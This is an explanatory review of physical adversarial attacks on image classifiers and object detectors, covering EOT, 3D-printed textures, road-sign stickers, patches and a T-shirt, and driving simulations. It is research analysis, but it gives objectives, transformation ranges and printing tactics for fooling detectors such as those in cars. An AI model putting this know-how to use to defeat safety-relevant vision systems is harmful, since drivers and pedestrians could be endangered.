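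Athalye and colleagues report the same tendency. Making an image robust to rotations of up to 30° requires a smaller change than making it robust to rotation, translation and rescaling together, and 3D objects generally need larger changes than flat pictures. As an extreme example of a T that is too wide, they describe a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value between 0 and 1. This would defeat any attack, but it would also leave nothing for a classifier to recognise. A defender can therefore widen the range of random transformations only as far as the object remains recognisable.

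Choosing T is therefore a compromise. If T is too narrow, the example fails in views that the attacker left out, and Athalye and colleagues offer no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. If T is too wide, part of the optimisation is wasted on views that may never occur. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) measured a similar trade-off for an attack that applies random changes of perspective so that its examples will fool other networks. The average success rate rose from 76.2% to 82.9% as the largest permitted distortion increased from 0.1 to 0.6, then fell to 78.1% at 0.9. The paper attributes the decline to poor gradients from heavily distorted views. The attack was designed to transfer between models, not to survive the transformations themselves, so the best setting for an attack on a physical object could well be different.

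### The average view and the worst view

The EOT objective does not require the attack to succeed in every view. The logarithm gives more weight to failing views, but a large gain in five views can still outweigh a failure in a sixth. The objective is therefore fine for an attacker who needs most photographs to work, but less suitable for one who needs all of them to.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, replaced the equal weights with adjustable ones. With F_i as the attacker's loss under transformation i, they solve

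min over δ of max over w of [ Σ w_i F_i(δ) − (γ/2) · ‖w − 1/K‖² ]

where the K weights w_i are non-negative and add up to 1. The inner maximisation puts more weight on the transformations under which the attack does worst, and the last term stops the weights from drifting too far from equality. When γ is very large, the weights stay at 1/K and the method is EOT. When γ is zero, only the worst transformation counts.

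They tested both methods on four CIFAR-10 classifiers with six views of each image: the original, two mirror images, a change of brightness, a change of contrast curve, and a crop. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 0.03. EOT fooled the classifiers in about 88% of all views, but only 61% of images fooled them in all six. The adjustable weights raised the 61% to 67%. The relative gain, averaged over the four classifiers, was 9.39%. On one classifier, accuracy on horizontally mirrored images fell from 21.9% to 18.1%, while accuracy on the originals rose from 10.8% to 12.1%, so the method strengthened the attack on the hard views and weakened it on the easy ones. The gain is modest, and the gap between 88% and 61% is probably more important for anyone reading results on EOT, because an average over views reveals little about how many objects fool a classifier in every view.

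### Measuring the change as the classifier receives it

The first version limited the change to the image itself. By the 2018 version, Athalye and colleagues were limiting the difference between the two images after transformation:

E_(t∼T) [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

where d is some measure of distance. For a flat picture under small rotations the two limits are much alike. They differ when x is a texture, the flat colour pattern that a graphics program wraps around a 3D model. A large change to a part of the texture that faces the camera in one pose out of ten appears in only a tenth of the images, and the expected distance counts it accordingly.

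For d they chose the Euclidean distance in LAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. LAB gives each colour a lightness L and two other coordinates, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Its designers intended equal distances to look equally different to a person, which equal distances in red, green and blue values don't. If a medium grey has all three values at 128, raising the green value by 10 moves the colour about 7.5 units in LAB, while raising the blue value by 10 moves it about 5.8. The two changes count equally under an ℓ∞ limit, but the LAB penalty is larger for the green one.

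Distance in LAB matches human vision only approximately. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) notes that later colour-difference formulas, such as CIEDE2000, correct some of LAB's errors. It still uses LAB because the later formulas aren't a simple distance in any colour space, which makes them harder to optimise.

Since a limit on expected distance is hard to project onto, Athalye and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's penalty form:

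maximise E_(t∼T) [ log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Both terms sit inside one expectation, so the same K samples serve for both. Each step draws the transformations, applies each to the altered and the original input, and differentiates the whole bracket. The only projection left is the clipping to valid pixel values. (The October 2017 version converted the difference t(x) − t(x′) to LAB instead of converting the two images separately. Because the conversion isn't linear, that formula doesn't measure the distance between two colours, and the 2018 version corrects it.)

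The attacker still has to choose λ. For flat pictures, Athalye and colleagues fixed one value. For 3D objects, they tried four and write that they kept the smallest λ that still produced the target label in over 90% of 100 new views. They presumably meant the largest, since a larger λ penalises visible change more heavily and so gives a subtler texture.

### Differentiating through a renderer

The variable in EOT can be anything that leads to the classifier's input through steps with usable derivatives, so it needn't be an image of the same size as that input. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for instance, the attacker changes a short code that a neural network decodes into a 256 by 256 pixel image, and averages the loss over random resizing and cropping to the classifier's format.

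For a solid object, the variable is the texture and the transformation is rendering, the calculation that turns a 3D model into a picture. A renderer is a large program that nobody wrote with derivatives in mind. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating it by noticing that, once the pose, the camera and the lighting are fixed, the picture depends on the texture in a very simple way:

t(x) = Mx + b

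Each pixel on the screen shows a small patch of the texture, so its value is a weighted sum of a few texture pixels. Those weights form one row of the matrix M. The vector b holds whatever doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background. Standard renderers compute which texture coordinates belong to each screen pixel, and the group modified one to output those coordinates.

Suppose a screen pixel is a mix of 70% texture pixel A and 30% texture pixel B, and the target's log-probability rises at a rate of 2 as the screen pixel gets brighter. This screen pixel contributes a slope of 1.4 to A and 0.6 to B. Adding up the contributions of all screen pixels is the same as multiplying the screen's gradient by Mᵀ, the transpose of M. Texture pixels on the far side of the object have a slope of zero in this pose, but can have nonzero slopes in poses where they are visible.

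Rendering a texture x can be written as t(x) = Mx + b, where M is a very large matrix whose entries are mostly zero. For a texture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and a picture of 299 by 299, M has about 375 billion entries for each colour. If each pixel in the picture blends four texture pixels, fewer than 360,000 of those entries are nonzero, so the multiplication is quick. The same formula covers simple changes of lighting, since doubling the brightness doubles M and b, and adding a constant changes only b. Flat pictures are simpler, with t(x) = Ax + b, where A rotates, shifts or rescales the image.

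The renderer has to compute a new M and b for every new pose, and this was the slow part. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 poses at each step but reused up to 32 from the step before, so as few as eight had to be new. Consecutive gradients therefore share much of their sampling error, but a long run still covers many poses.

The formula is exact only for a simple renderer. In a real scene, light bounces off one part of an object onto another, which multiplies texture values together, and Mx + b has no term for these products. The formula also keeps the shape and lighting fixed, so the attacker can optimise only the colours. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) derived slopes for lighting and shape as well, assuming matte surfaces and distant light sources, and constructed a single lighting condition that fools a classifier from several angles. *DTA* (2022) handled shadows and reflections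 by training a neural network to imitate a photo-realistic renderer and running EOT through the network. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) uses a differentiable renderer for the vehicle with its adversarial texture and a more realistic one for the vehicle with its original paint. The averaging over sampled views has changed much less than the renderers. *RenderBender* (2024) surveys attacks that use differentiable rendering and lists recent ones that still use EOT, including patches that mislead networks that estimate distance from a single image.

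## Late 2017 to 2018: tests on images, rendered objects and 3D prints

The cat in OpenAI's post was a single success. To find out how often the method works, a group called labsix (Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok) ran it on 1,000 photographs, then on computer models of ten objects, and finally on two objects that they 3D-printed and photographed.

Every experiment attacked the same network, a standard pre-trained Inception v3 that correctly labels 78.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The attacks were white-box, and the researchers tested the adversarial examples on the same network whose gradients they had used to make them. They drew the target classes at random, so they couldn't favour easy ones.

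Their main measure was adversariality, the share of transformed views in which the classifier's top answer is the target:

adversariality = E_(t∼T) [ C(t(x′), y_t) ]

C is 1 if the classifier labels the transformed input t(x′) as the target y_t, and 0 otherwise. They estimated its mean from new transformations drawn after the optimisation had finished. A view counts the same whether the target's probability is 99% or only just the highest, and any other wrong label counts as a failure.

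### The ranges

The group used a different transformation distribution for each kind of test. All values within each range were equally likely. Colours and brightness are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Flat images | Rendered objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | Any | Any |
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 | – | – |
| Camera distance | – | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Shift | Anywhere in the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
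| Background, per colour | – | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

The experiments tested changes in angle severely but changes in distance only mildly. The camera could see the solid objects from any side, but its furthest position was only 1.2 times as far away as its nearest (the distances have no stated unit). For the flat images, the largest scale was about 1.6 times the smallest. The Illinois group's two distances for its stop signs differed by a factor of three, and a car driving towards a sign covers a much wider range than that.

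### Photographs and rendered objects

For the flat images, Athalye and colleagues took the first 1,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, gave each a random target and tested each altered picture under 1,000 random transformations. For the solid objects, they downloaded ten 3D models: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. They computed textures for 20 random targets per model, 200 in all, and rendered each in 100 random poses.

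| | Correct label, unaltered | Correct label, altered | Target label, unaltered | Target label, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 70.0% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 96.4% |
| 200 textures on 10 rendered objects | 68.8% | 1.1% | 0.01% | 83.4% |

Success rates for the flat images vary little around their mean, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, which Athalye and colleagues submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in October 2017, gives the same mean and also the extremes. The least successful of the 1,000 images still produced its target in 80.1% of views. Even a closely related target could fail in some views. For one image of a tiger cat, the randomly chosen target was "tiger", but in one of the four views shown, the classifier gave "tiger cat" a probability of 59% and "tiger" only 22%.

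Results for the rendered objects vary much more, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points and what the group describes as a long tail of poor results. In the October version, which covered five models and 100 textures, the best texture produced its target in every pose and the worst in none. For a turtle whose target was the dog breed "Bouvier des Flandres", the classifier gave that label probabilities of 1%, 6%, 21% and 84% in four sampled poses. For a baseball whose target was "Airedale", another breed, the probabilities were 94%, 6%, 96% and 18%.

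In all eight of those poses, however, the classifier gave the true class 1% or less. The attack had removed the correct labels, turtle and baseball, but had not reliably replaced them with a dog label. On average, the altered objects received the target label in 83.4% of poses, the correct label in 1.1% and other wrong labels in 15.5%. An attacker who only wants the object to go unrecognised would count the other wrong labels as successes too.

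The tail may be partly due to limited effort. The group tried only four values of λ for each texture, and since the mean over all textures is below 90%, some of them can't have reached the group's 90% target with any of the four. More values, or a longer optimisation, might have brought a few more up to 90%. *Multiview-Robust 3D Adversarial Examples of Real-world Objects* (2020) later reported textures that succeed from every viewpoint on a complete grid of whole-number spherical coordinates, instead of a random sample, though these tests also used rendered images.

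### Errors that need no attack

The classifier labelled the unaltered photographs correctly in only 70.0% of transformed views. If every wrong label counted as a successful attack, the success rate without any alteration would have been 30% on the flat images and 31.2% on the rendered objects.

The transformations themselves cause only part of this. Inception v3 gets 78.0% of ImageNet right without them, so roughly 22 of the 30 points are errors it would have made anyway, and rotation, rescaling, noise and the rest account for about 8. (The comparison is rough, because the 78.0% comes from the whole validation set and the 70.0% from its first 1,000 images.)

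The average loss was 8 points, but the effect on single pictures could be large. The random sample in the October version includes an unaltered photograph of an altar, for which the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 87%, 59%, 38% and 2% in four views. For a Persian cat, the probability was 97%, 99% and 95% in three views and 19% in the fourth. Someone who can choose the view could therefore cause some errors without altering the original image. For a speedboat, the probability was never above 14%, so the classifier was already wrong in the views shown before the attack made it label the boat a crossword puzzle.

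Some of the rendered objects were also hard to recognise before the attack. In four sampled poses, the classifier gave the unaltered dog's true class probabilities of 1%, 32%, 12% and 0%. Mean accuracy on unaltered objects was 84.0% across the five 3D models in the October version, and it fell to 68.8% when the group doubled the number of models. If the results for the first five stayed the same, the five new models averaged about 54%. On the same assumption, their adversariality was about 83%, so the attack worked nearly as well on objects that the classifier often got wrong before they were altered.

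The target-label results are much stronger evidence for EOT than the fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 1%, since nearly a third of the views were already misclassified without the attack. Unaltered inputs received the randomly chosen target label in 0.01% of views, so natural errors explain almost none of the 96.4% and 83.4% rates for adversarial inputs.

### Getting the texture through a printer

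In simulation, the attacker knows the distribution of transformations T exactly, because the same program generates the views for the attack and for the test. The distribution for a printed object is unknown, so Athalye and colleagues had to guess one wide enough to include the changes that the printer, the room and the camera would introduce.

The labsix group used commercial full-colour 3D printing, which produced large colour errors that differed from one print to the next. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who made the adversarial eyeglass frames of 2016, had dealt with printing error by mapping the colours that their printer actually produced, but this works only if the printer makes the same error every time. The labsix group instead added random colour errors to T, so that the optimisation had to find a texture that worked despite them.

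A made-up example shows why this can succeed. Suppose one patch of the turtle's shell has a red value of 0.6 and the patch beside it has 0.4. The simulated printer multiplies all red values by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, then adds a random amount between −0.15 and 0.15. The first patch can come out anywhere from 0.27 to 0.93, and the second anywhere from 0.13 to 0.67, so a texture that depends on a red value of exactly 0.6 will fail in most samples.

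The difference between the two patches is much more stable. Both patches get the same added amount, which cancels in the subtraction, and the factor changes the difference from 0.2 to between 0.14 and 0.26. If the light then halves or doubles all the values, the difference is still between 0.07 and 0.52 (ignoring values that go past the limits of 0 and 1), so the first patch is redder in every sample. EOT averages over these samples, so it favours textures that work through such contrasts.

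The simulation is crude because a real printer may reproduce pale colours well and fail on saturated ones, which a single factor per colour channel can't imitate. The group expected that a better printer, or a more accurate model of the colours it can print, would have allowed a less visible texture. They did not report a print made without the colour errors in T, so the experiment shows that the whole procedure works but not how much simulating those errors contributes.

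### The turtle and the baseball

The group printed a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each.

| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target "rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target "espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Athalye and colleagues also printed both objects with their ordinary textures, and the classifier labelled those correctly in every photograph. Errors on the adversarial prints therefore can't be due to the angle or the camera alone, which makes the printed results easier to interpret than the simulated ones. The perfect accuracy on the ordinary prints may also reflect the choice of objects, since the turtle and the baseball were among the easiest of the rendered models to recognise. In the October version's samples, the unaltered baseball got 100%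 in every pose shown.

The results counter the general argument that a change of view makes adversarial examples harmless. The Illinois group had proposed a majority vote over many frames as a defence. If the frames resembled these photographs, the vote would label the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso, which would help the attacker. The group's narrower claim was about detectors, and a classifier's errors on a turtle don't settle it. Other researchers investigated that claim with road signs.

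The wrong answers that missed the target were often close to it. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", in that order. The classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". Probably the turtle's texture contains features the network associates with guns in general, and small changes of view decide which related class comes first. Counting only the exact target therefore understates what some attackers would achieve. An attacker trying to trigger an alarm that responds to any weapon would succeed with "revolver" as well as "rifle". The scoring also favours the classifier by counting any of ImageNet's five turtle classes as correct but only one class as the target.

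### How far the printed results go

Athalye and colleagues took the 100 photographs by walking around the objects and moving them up and down, and they say in a footnote that they avoid the word "random" for this reason. The turtle's 82% is therefore best read as a description of these photographs. If the views had been random and independent, the usual 95% margin of error would put the turtle's true rate between about 73% and 88%, and the baseball's between 49% and 68%. Even those ranges are probably too narrow, because people choose convenient angles and neighbouring photographs look alike.

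Testing only two objects is a more serious limit. In simulation, the standard deviation of adversariality across textures was 21.7 points. The turtle's 82% is close to the simulated mean of 83.4%, and the baseball's 59% is a little over one standard deviation below it, so neither result is unusual. But the group doesn't report how these two textures scored in simulation under the wider ranges used for printing, so it's unclear whether the baseball did worse because of the printing or because "espresso" was a hard target for a baseball. Two objects are also too few to show how often printed objects would score far below average.

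The group also photographed the turtle under very different lighting, and the classifier still labelled it "rifle" in the three pictures they show. This suggests that their rough simulation covered a fair range of real conditions. Conditions outside that range, such as a camera ten times as far away, would need a separate test.

Some of the alterations are also easy to see, though the group writes that many examples look identical to the originals and that all remain recognisable. They base these claims on the penalty for visible change and did not test them with people. A visible pattern may not matter much if a person still sees a turtle, but it does matter if the attacker needs to avoid suspicion.

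The published figures for the size of the change probably mix two units, so they may not support the group's statement that solid objects need larger changes than flat images. The mean distance per pixel is given as 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for flat images and 5.9 × 10⁻³ for rendered objects, about a hundred times as much. The October version gave the same figure for flat images but only 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ for rendered objects. That version measured distance in red, green and blue values, while the published one uses LAB, where the numbers are much larger because lightness runs from 0 to 100. The group probably forgot to convert the figure for flat images. If so, the real difference between flat images and solid objects was much smaller than the published figures suggest.

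### From the ICLR submission to the published paper

The October version is headed "Under review as a conference paper at ICLR 2018". Athalye and colleagues also prepared a shorter version, with the same results, for a workshop on machine learning and security. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2018, where they gave an oral presentation.

The photographs and their results did not change between the two conference versions. The simulated test grew from five models to ten, and standard deviations replaced the minimum and maximum values. Losing the minimum is a slight loss, because its value of 0.0% showed that some textures failed altogether.

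The claims became more careful between the October version and the ICML version. In October, Athalye and colleagues wrote that they "definitively show that adversarial examples pose a real threat in the physical world" and described objects that were adversarial "from every viewpoint". In the ICML version, the real threat became a practical concern, and every viewpoint became a variety of viewpoints. They also added the footnote about how they took the photographs, the admission that some changes are noticeable, and a paragraph on when EOT fails. The caption to the first picture still describes the turtle as altered to be classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", although the classifier gave 18 of the 100 photographs another label.

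The published version also adds a paragraph arguing that random transformations of the input are not a secure defence. The 2D experiment supports this claim for the ranges in the table, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested it on published defences in the same year.

### An attempt to reproduce the results

Prabhant Singh, of the University of Tartu, repeated part of the work for the ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge, in which participants tried to replicate papers submitted to the conference. He implemented EOT for flat images and used it to make Inception v3 classify a picture of a tabby cat as guacamole, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. He confirmed that the picture remained adversarial under transformations within the chosen distribution. When he rotated it beyond that range, the probability of "guacamole" fell, but the label stayed among the ten most likely.

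Singh also tested whether the examples fooled other networks. He used his cat and three photographs of the printed turtle, taken at a machine learning conference, with six networks from Keras, a software library. These are his results for the cat and one of the turtle photographs:

| Network | Cat (target "guacamole") | Printed turtle (target "rifle") |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Flatworm, 100% | Pencil sharpener, 67.7% |
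| Inception-ResNet v2 | Comic book, 100% | Comic book, 100% |
| Xception | Necklace, 92.5% | Table lamp, 84.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Tabby cat, 35% | Bucket, 20% |
| VGG-19 | Tabby cat, 47.9% | Mask, 10.9% |
| VGG-16 | Tabby cat, 34.8% | Turtle, 3.6% |

None of the networks gave the target label for either picture, including the Keras copy of Inception v3, which has the same design as the attacked network but different weights. EOT averages over views of an object, not over networks, so there was no particular reason to expect the target label to transfer to other networks.

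Singh concluded that the turtle was robust even outside the chosen distribution, because five of the six networks mislabelled it. The evidence for this is thin. One network labelled both a cat and a turtle a comic book with 100% confidence, which suggests a fault in how the pictures were prepared. In Keras, the first three networks in the table expect pixel values between −1 and 1, and the other three expect a much larger range. A picture in the wrong range could easily produce confident but unrelated labels, which is what the first three networks gave. The other three recognised the cat and had low confidence in their labels for the turtle. Singh lists no results for a photograph of an ordinary printed turtle, which would have shown whether the adversarial texture caused the mislabelling.

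## 2017 to 2026: attacks on road signs, clothing and camera-fed AI systems

The labsix group computed the turtle's texture from simulated views alone. Other groups working on physical attacks started from photographs of the real object. A photograph records glare, lens blur and the camera's colour processing, which a simple simulation leaves out, but an attacker can take only a limited number of photographs.

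### Photographs in place of simulated views

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, took this route in 2016 with printed eyeglass frames. The frames make a face recognition network either fail to recognise the wearer or take the wearer for someone else. With X as a set of photographs of the wearer and r as the colours of the frames, the attack solves

minimise over r: Σ_(x∈X) L(x + r, y_t)

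where L is the network's loss for the target person y_t. Two further terms penalise abrupt changes of colour and colours that the printer can't produce.

Dividing the sum by the number of photographs gives an average, so the attack is EOT with a distribution that gives each photograph in X equal probability and every other view zero probability. As with PGD on five fixed scales, the optimiser can produce a pattern that relies on incidental details of the views in X and may fail in other views.

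Sharif and colleagues partly avoided this problem. At each step they also randomly moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses shift on the nose. This was EOT over a very narrow distribution, some months before the method was named.

Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of the photographs. Of six attempts to pass as a randomly chosen person, four worked in at least 87% of the photographs and two in about 16%. The frames were brightly patterned. An invisible pattern would probably have failed, because printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9 brightness steps, compared with an average change of 1.7 steps when the attack could alter the whole face in software.

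### The stop-sign exchange

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined the two approaches. They photographed road signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added random crops, changes of brightness and geometric distortions in software. They argued that purely synthetic transformations, such as those of Athalye and colleagues, can miss physical effects. Their objective, in the version published in 2018, is

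minimise over δ: λ · ‖M·δ‖p + NPS + E_(x∼X) [ J(f(x + T_x(M·δ)), y_t) ]

Here J is the loss for the target label and f is the classifier. The mask M limits the perturbation δ to chosen parts of the sign, which can be shaped like graffiti. T_x moves and distorts the perturbation to match the sign in photograph x, and NPS is Sharif and colleagues' penalty for unprintable colours.

The researchers tested the signs on two small classifiers they had built, one for American signs and one for mostly German ones. The attack aimed to make both classifiers read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The still photographs covered 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from 5 to 40 feet. For the road test, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth video frame.

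| Alteration | Classifier | Target label, stills | Target label, road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

A view counted only if the classifier labelled an unaltered sign correctly from the same position, so the results exclude ordinary errors. But some margins were thin. From 5 feet and 45°, the American classifier gave the target label 37% and "stop" 31%.

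The Illinois group, which had played down the danger to cars in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), replied in October. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group attributed the difference to the way Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. A close crop, resized to a standard format, removes most of the effect of distance and much of the effect of angle. A detector has to place its own box, which is rarely centred on the sign. The classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had fewer pixels to overcome.

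The objection to the cropping was partly right. In a later test with looser, partly random crops, Eykholt and colleagues found that the black and white stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other. But the classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, so precise cropping mainly affected which wrong label they gave.

Eykholt and colleagues had computed the signs against two small classifiers, so the detector test showed only whether the attack transferred to YOLO, not what would happen if someone attacked YOLO directly. Lu and colleagues were careful to claim only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector.

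In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand in every frame, which let them map the gradients from a fixed set of 60 training frames back to one flat pattern and average them. When they pasted the finished patterns into video frames, Faster R-CNN almost never found the sign. They then printed three patterns, fixed them to a real sign and drove past with an unaltered sign nearby.

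| Pattern | Altered sign detected, pasted into video | Altered sign detected, printed | Unaltered sign detected on the same drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 110 | 65% | 58% |
| 2 | 10 of 110 | 43% | 48% |
| 3 (most extreme) | 1 of 40 | 37% | 74% |

Only the third pattern clearly worked when printed, and its effect depended on the background. In front of trees, the detector found the altered sign in 17% of frames and the unaltered one in 92%. Against the sky, the figures were 49% and 63%. The unaltered sign was smaller, 20 inches across instead of 30, so the comparison probably understates the effect. However, as a rival group pointed out, the pattern was so strong that people also had trouble seeing the sign against the trees.

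An experiment with faces in the same paper showed that a pattern optimised on a fixed set of images can fail on new ones. Lu and colleagues optimised a pattern over 60 frames of one person's face. With a small perturbation, the face detector missed the face in all 60 frames but found it in 16 of 20 frames from a video not used in the attack, because the pattern had fitted the particular frames it was optimised on. A large perturbation carried over to the new video, where the detector found the face in only 1 of the 20 frames.

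Patterns that worked across many frames also resisted simple defences. Halving the resolution of an image and enlarging it again restored detection in all ten cases where the attack had used a single image. With the first multi-frame pattern, the same treatment raised detection only from 1 to 8 of 110 frames. Small stickers worked occasionally on stop signs and never on faces.

### Averaging over boxes

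Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, applied EOT to Faster R-CNN directly. This detector first proposes many regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one. A single sign can fall within several overlapping regions of different sizes, and the attack has to mislead the classifier in all of them. Chen and colleagues put a second average inside the expectation:

minimise E_(x∼X, t∼T) [ (1/m) · Σ_r L(region r of the scene, y_t) ] + c · ‖x′ − x_o‖²

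At each step they drew a background x and a transformation t, pasted the altered sign x′ into the scene, and averaged the loss over the m regions that the detector proposed. The last term keeps x′ close to the ordinary sign x_o. The detector's step for discarding surplus regions has no usable gradient, so they ran it normally and treated the surviving regions as fixed while computing the gradient. The Illinois group had expected the uncertain position of the box to disrupt adversarial patterns, but EOT can average over shifts in the box as it does over other changes of view.

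Chen and colleagues altered only the red part of the sign and left the word STOP white. They set a printed sign beside a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 mph.

| Attacker's target | Frames | Stop sign | Another object | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

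The detector found the real sign in every frame. This result contradicts the Illinois group's argument about voting, at least for this detector, since no vote over these frames would have identified an altered sign as a stop sign. Making the detector report the target label was much harder than making it miss the sign, and the three altered signs looked strange. Fainter versions did far worse in indoor tests. One designed to be detected as "person" caused an error of any kind in only 13% of positions.

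In the indoor tests, the detector recognised all three of the stronger signs as stop signs from 5 feet away and 60° to the side. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their transformation distribution, which did not include the distortion from viewing a sign at an angle. The signs also did not transfer reliably to other detectors. Seven others each found a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 indoor photographs of the sign made to cause any error. For the "person" sign, the number ranged from 1 to all 15, depending on the detector.

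The ShapeShifter researchers wrote in *Talk Proposal* (2019) that the method is straightforward if one can model the real-world transformations accurately. More often, they had to repeatedly compute, print and test a pattern.

### Patches and clothing

In December 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues removed the link to a particular object. Their adversarial patch is a printed design that produces a chosen label wherever it appears in a picture, which *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) describes as independent of both position and input. The optimisation averages over scenes and positions as well as transformations:

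maximise over p: E_(x∼X, l∼L, t∼T) [ log P(y_t | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operation A transforms patch p by t and pastes it into scene x at location l. The attacker doesn't try to hide the change, which can be as strong as printing allows, and limits only its area. In exchange, the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* compared this patch with other attacks on road-sign classifiers, and a variant of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers was the strongest attack.

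Clothing needs a wider distribution of transformations than flat signs because cloth folds. Rotation, scale and perspective move all the points of a sign together, whereas a crease can bring two parts of a shirt's pattern together and hide what lies between them. In 2020 Kaidi Xu and colleagues added this deformation to T to design a T-shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector. They filmed someone moving in a shirt with a checkerboard print and tracked the corners of the squares. They then estimated how the rest of the cloth moved using a thin plate spline, a formula that bends a surface as smoothly as possible through given points. The shirt defeated YOLOv2 in 74% of cases in software and 57% in the physical world.

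Hand-marked corners and checkerboards work for a sign or the front of a shirt, but not for a whole car. A differentiable renderer lets an attacker cover every side of a curved object without registering photographs by hand. It also lets the attacker optimise shape and lighting, which are fixed in a photograph. However, the attack again depends on how well the simulation matches the real scene, a drawback that Eykholt and colleagues identified.

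### From a missed sign to a missed stop

An attack on a sign matters only if it changes what the car does. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questioned whether anyone would bother computing stickers for a stop sign, since covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes less skill. Cars also have to cope with signs that have blown down or were never put up. This is a good argument against using the stop sign as an example of a security threat. It is less persuasive for a pattern that looks like graffiti, because people would ignore the pattern but soon replace a missing sign.

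Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how attacks on road signs affect a whole driving system. They filmed full-size printed signs at distances from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. They then ran a simulated car and deleted some of its detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The car had a tracker, which retains an object through a few missed frames, and used planning and control software from two existing driving systems.

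None of the published attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph in conditions where it stopped reliably for an unaltered sign. The attacks worked mostly at long range. For example, the attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 m but in only 0.3% at 15 to 20 m. A car travelling at 35 mph that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop, so it detected the sign in time to stop.

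The attacks' success rates had also been inflated by counting views in which the detector missed even an unaltered sign. Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 71.2% against YOLOv2 over the nine ranges, but YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 m. An ordinary stop sign would have scored 66.4% by the same measure. Eykholt and colleagues avoided this mistake in 2017 by counting only views in which the unaltered sign was recognised correctly.

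Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to how earlier attacks had used EOT. Those attacks drew the size of the sign in the picture uniformly from a range, which gave too much weight to large, close signs. A sign of width L at distance D appears with size s = L·f/D, where f is the camera's focal length. If the car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign grows from size a to size b is proportional to 1/a − 1/b. As the sign grows from 30 to 100 pixels, it is therefore smaller than 60 pixels in about 71% of the frames, but uniform sampling draws those sizes only 43% of the time.

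Their second correction was to drop distances that don't affect the outcome. Once the car is too close to stop, it no longer matters whether it sees the sign, and beyond a certain distance it can't see the sign anyway. With both corrections, the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose from zero to these values:

| Attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method, on YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
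| A 2022 attack, on YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| The same attack, on YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

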